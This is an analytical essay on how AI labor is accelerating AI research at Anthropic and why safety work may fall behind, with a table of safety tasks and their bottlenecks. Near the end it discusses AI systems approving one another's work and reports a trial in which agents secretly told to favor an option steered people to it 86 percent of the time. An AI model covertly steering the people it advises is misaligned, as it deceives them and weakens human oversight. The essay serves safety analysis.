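METR estimates a much smaller speedup for Anthropic as a whole than the company's staff report for themselves. It found that the company's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express.

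METR considered those polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup can't be taken as the company's. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. But both numbers could be roughly right, because a twelvefold speedup on 55 percent of the work that sets the company's pace would, by Amdahl's law, double the overall pace.

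Tens of thousands of agents have so far about doubled Anthropic's pace, far less than the thousandfold increase one would expect from headcount alone. But these agents mostly assist people and are not yet as good as expert researchers. In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish emphasized METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

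The doubling still came sooner than some experts expected. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling is weak evidence for a compounding trend, and METR acknowledges that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

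### The same labor speeds up the danger

AI researchers that can do a year of safety work in a month can also do a year of work on more powerful AI in a month. Therefore, how much safety work people get done matters less than whether it is finished before the next dangerous system arrives.

Suppose that at today's pace a company would need 12 months to build its next model and 12 months to learn how to make that model safe. If AI speeds up both tasks tenfold, each takes 1.2 months, and the company finishes them together, as it would have without AI. But suppose 20 percent of the safety work depends on human judgment and can't go faster. Even if the rest goes 100 times faster, the safety work as a whole speeds up only 4.8 times. When the new model is ready after 1.2 months, the company has done less than half of the safety work it needs.

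Using more AI labor to double the speed of the automated part again would raise the company's overall speedup only from 4.8 times to 4.9, because human work takes up nearly all the remaining time. Delaying the model by about five and a half weeks would let the company finish. Cotra's plan to redirect AI labor is therefore most useful for safety work that hardly depends on people. If 99 percent of a task can be automated, doubling the speed of that part raises the overall speedup from about 50 times to 67.

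80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each faster generation of models leaves less time to check the next one before it starts helping to build its own successor. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the fifth doubling of software quality takes about six and a half weeks and the ninth takes about two. The most AI labor would be available for safety work in those last months, when people would have the least time to judge its results.

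Safety work could still keep pace where it resembles the work that creates the danger, as in computer security. However, defenders often have to wait for their organizations to act.

### Which safety tasks could fit into months

The table sorts safety tasks by what would still take time if AI labor were nearly unlimited. The sorting is a judgment based on evidence available in late 2026.

| Safety task | What AI labor could speed up | What would still take time |
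|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Finding flaws, writing and testing patches | Getting every organization to install them |
| Searching records for past incidents | Reading hundreds of millions of records | Human review of the worst cases |
| Fixing known faults in small models | Inventing and comparing methods | Short training runs |
| Proving that software meets a specification | Writing the proofs | Agreeing on the specification |
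| Testing alignment methods on the largest models | Planning experiments and analyzing results | Training runs of three months or more |
| Defending against new diseases | Designing vaccines and detectors | Factories, trials and giving people the vaccine |
| Making laws and treaties | Drafting text and designing inspections | Notice periods, votes and negotiation |
| Deciding to rely on a stronger AI system | Collecting evidence and finding objections | People understanding the evidence and agreeing on it |

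AI labor could speed up the first four tasks the most, because they are mostly digital and a computer or a person can check much of each result soon after an agent produces it.

Training runs put a firmer limit on testing the largest models. If each run takes three months and researchers need its results to plan the next, a twelve-month window allows four runs. Researchers could fit in more experiments by repeatedly modifying a model that has already finished its main training, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Better training methods would also help. If training efficiency doubled three times, a company could reproduce a 90-day model in about 11 days. Researchers could then study the capabilities of older models quickly, but the company would probably use the same gains to train a stronger model for the full 90 days.

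Some of the delay in making laws and treaties is deliberate. A notice period gives outsiders time to object, and they still need time to read a rule even if an AI system drafts it in an hour. A government that shortened these periods for emergencies would miss some of those objections.

Trust may be the hardest part to speed up. A company could save time by letting AI systems approve one another's work, but people would then be relying on the systems they were trying to judge. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't fully solve this. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned each AI agent an option to favor, then had the agents advise people on decisions. People chose the favored option 86 percent of the time.
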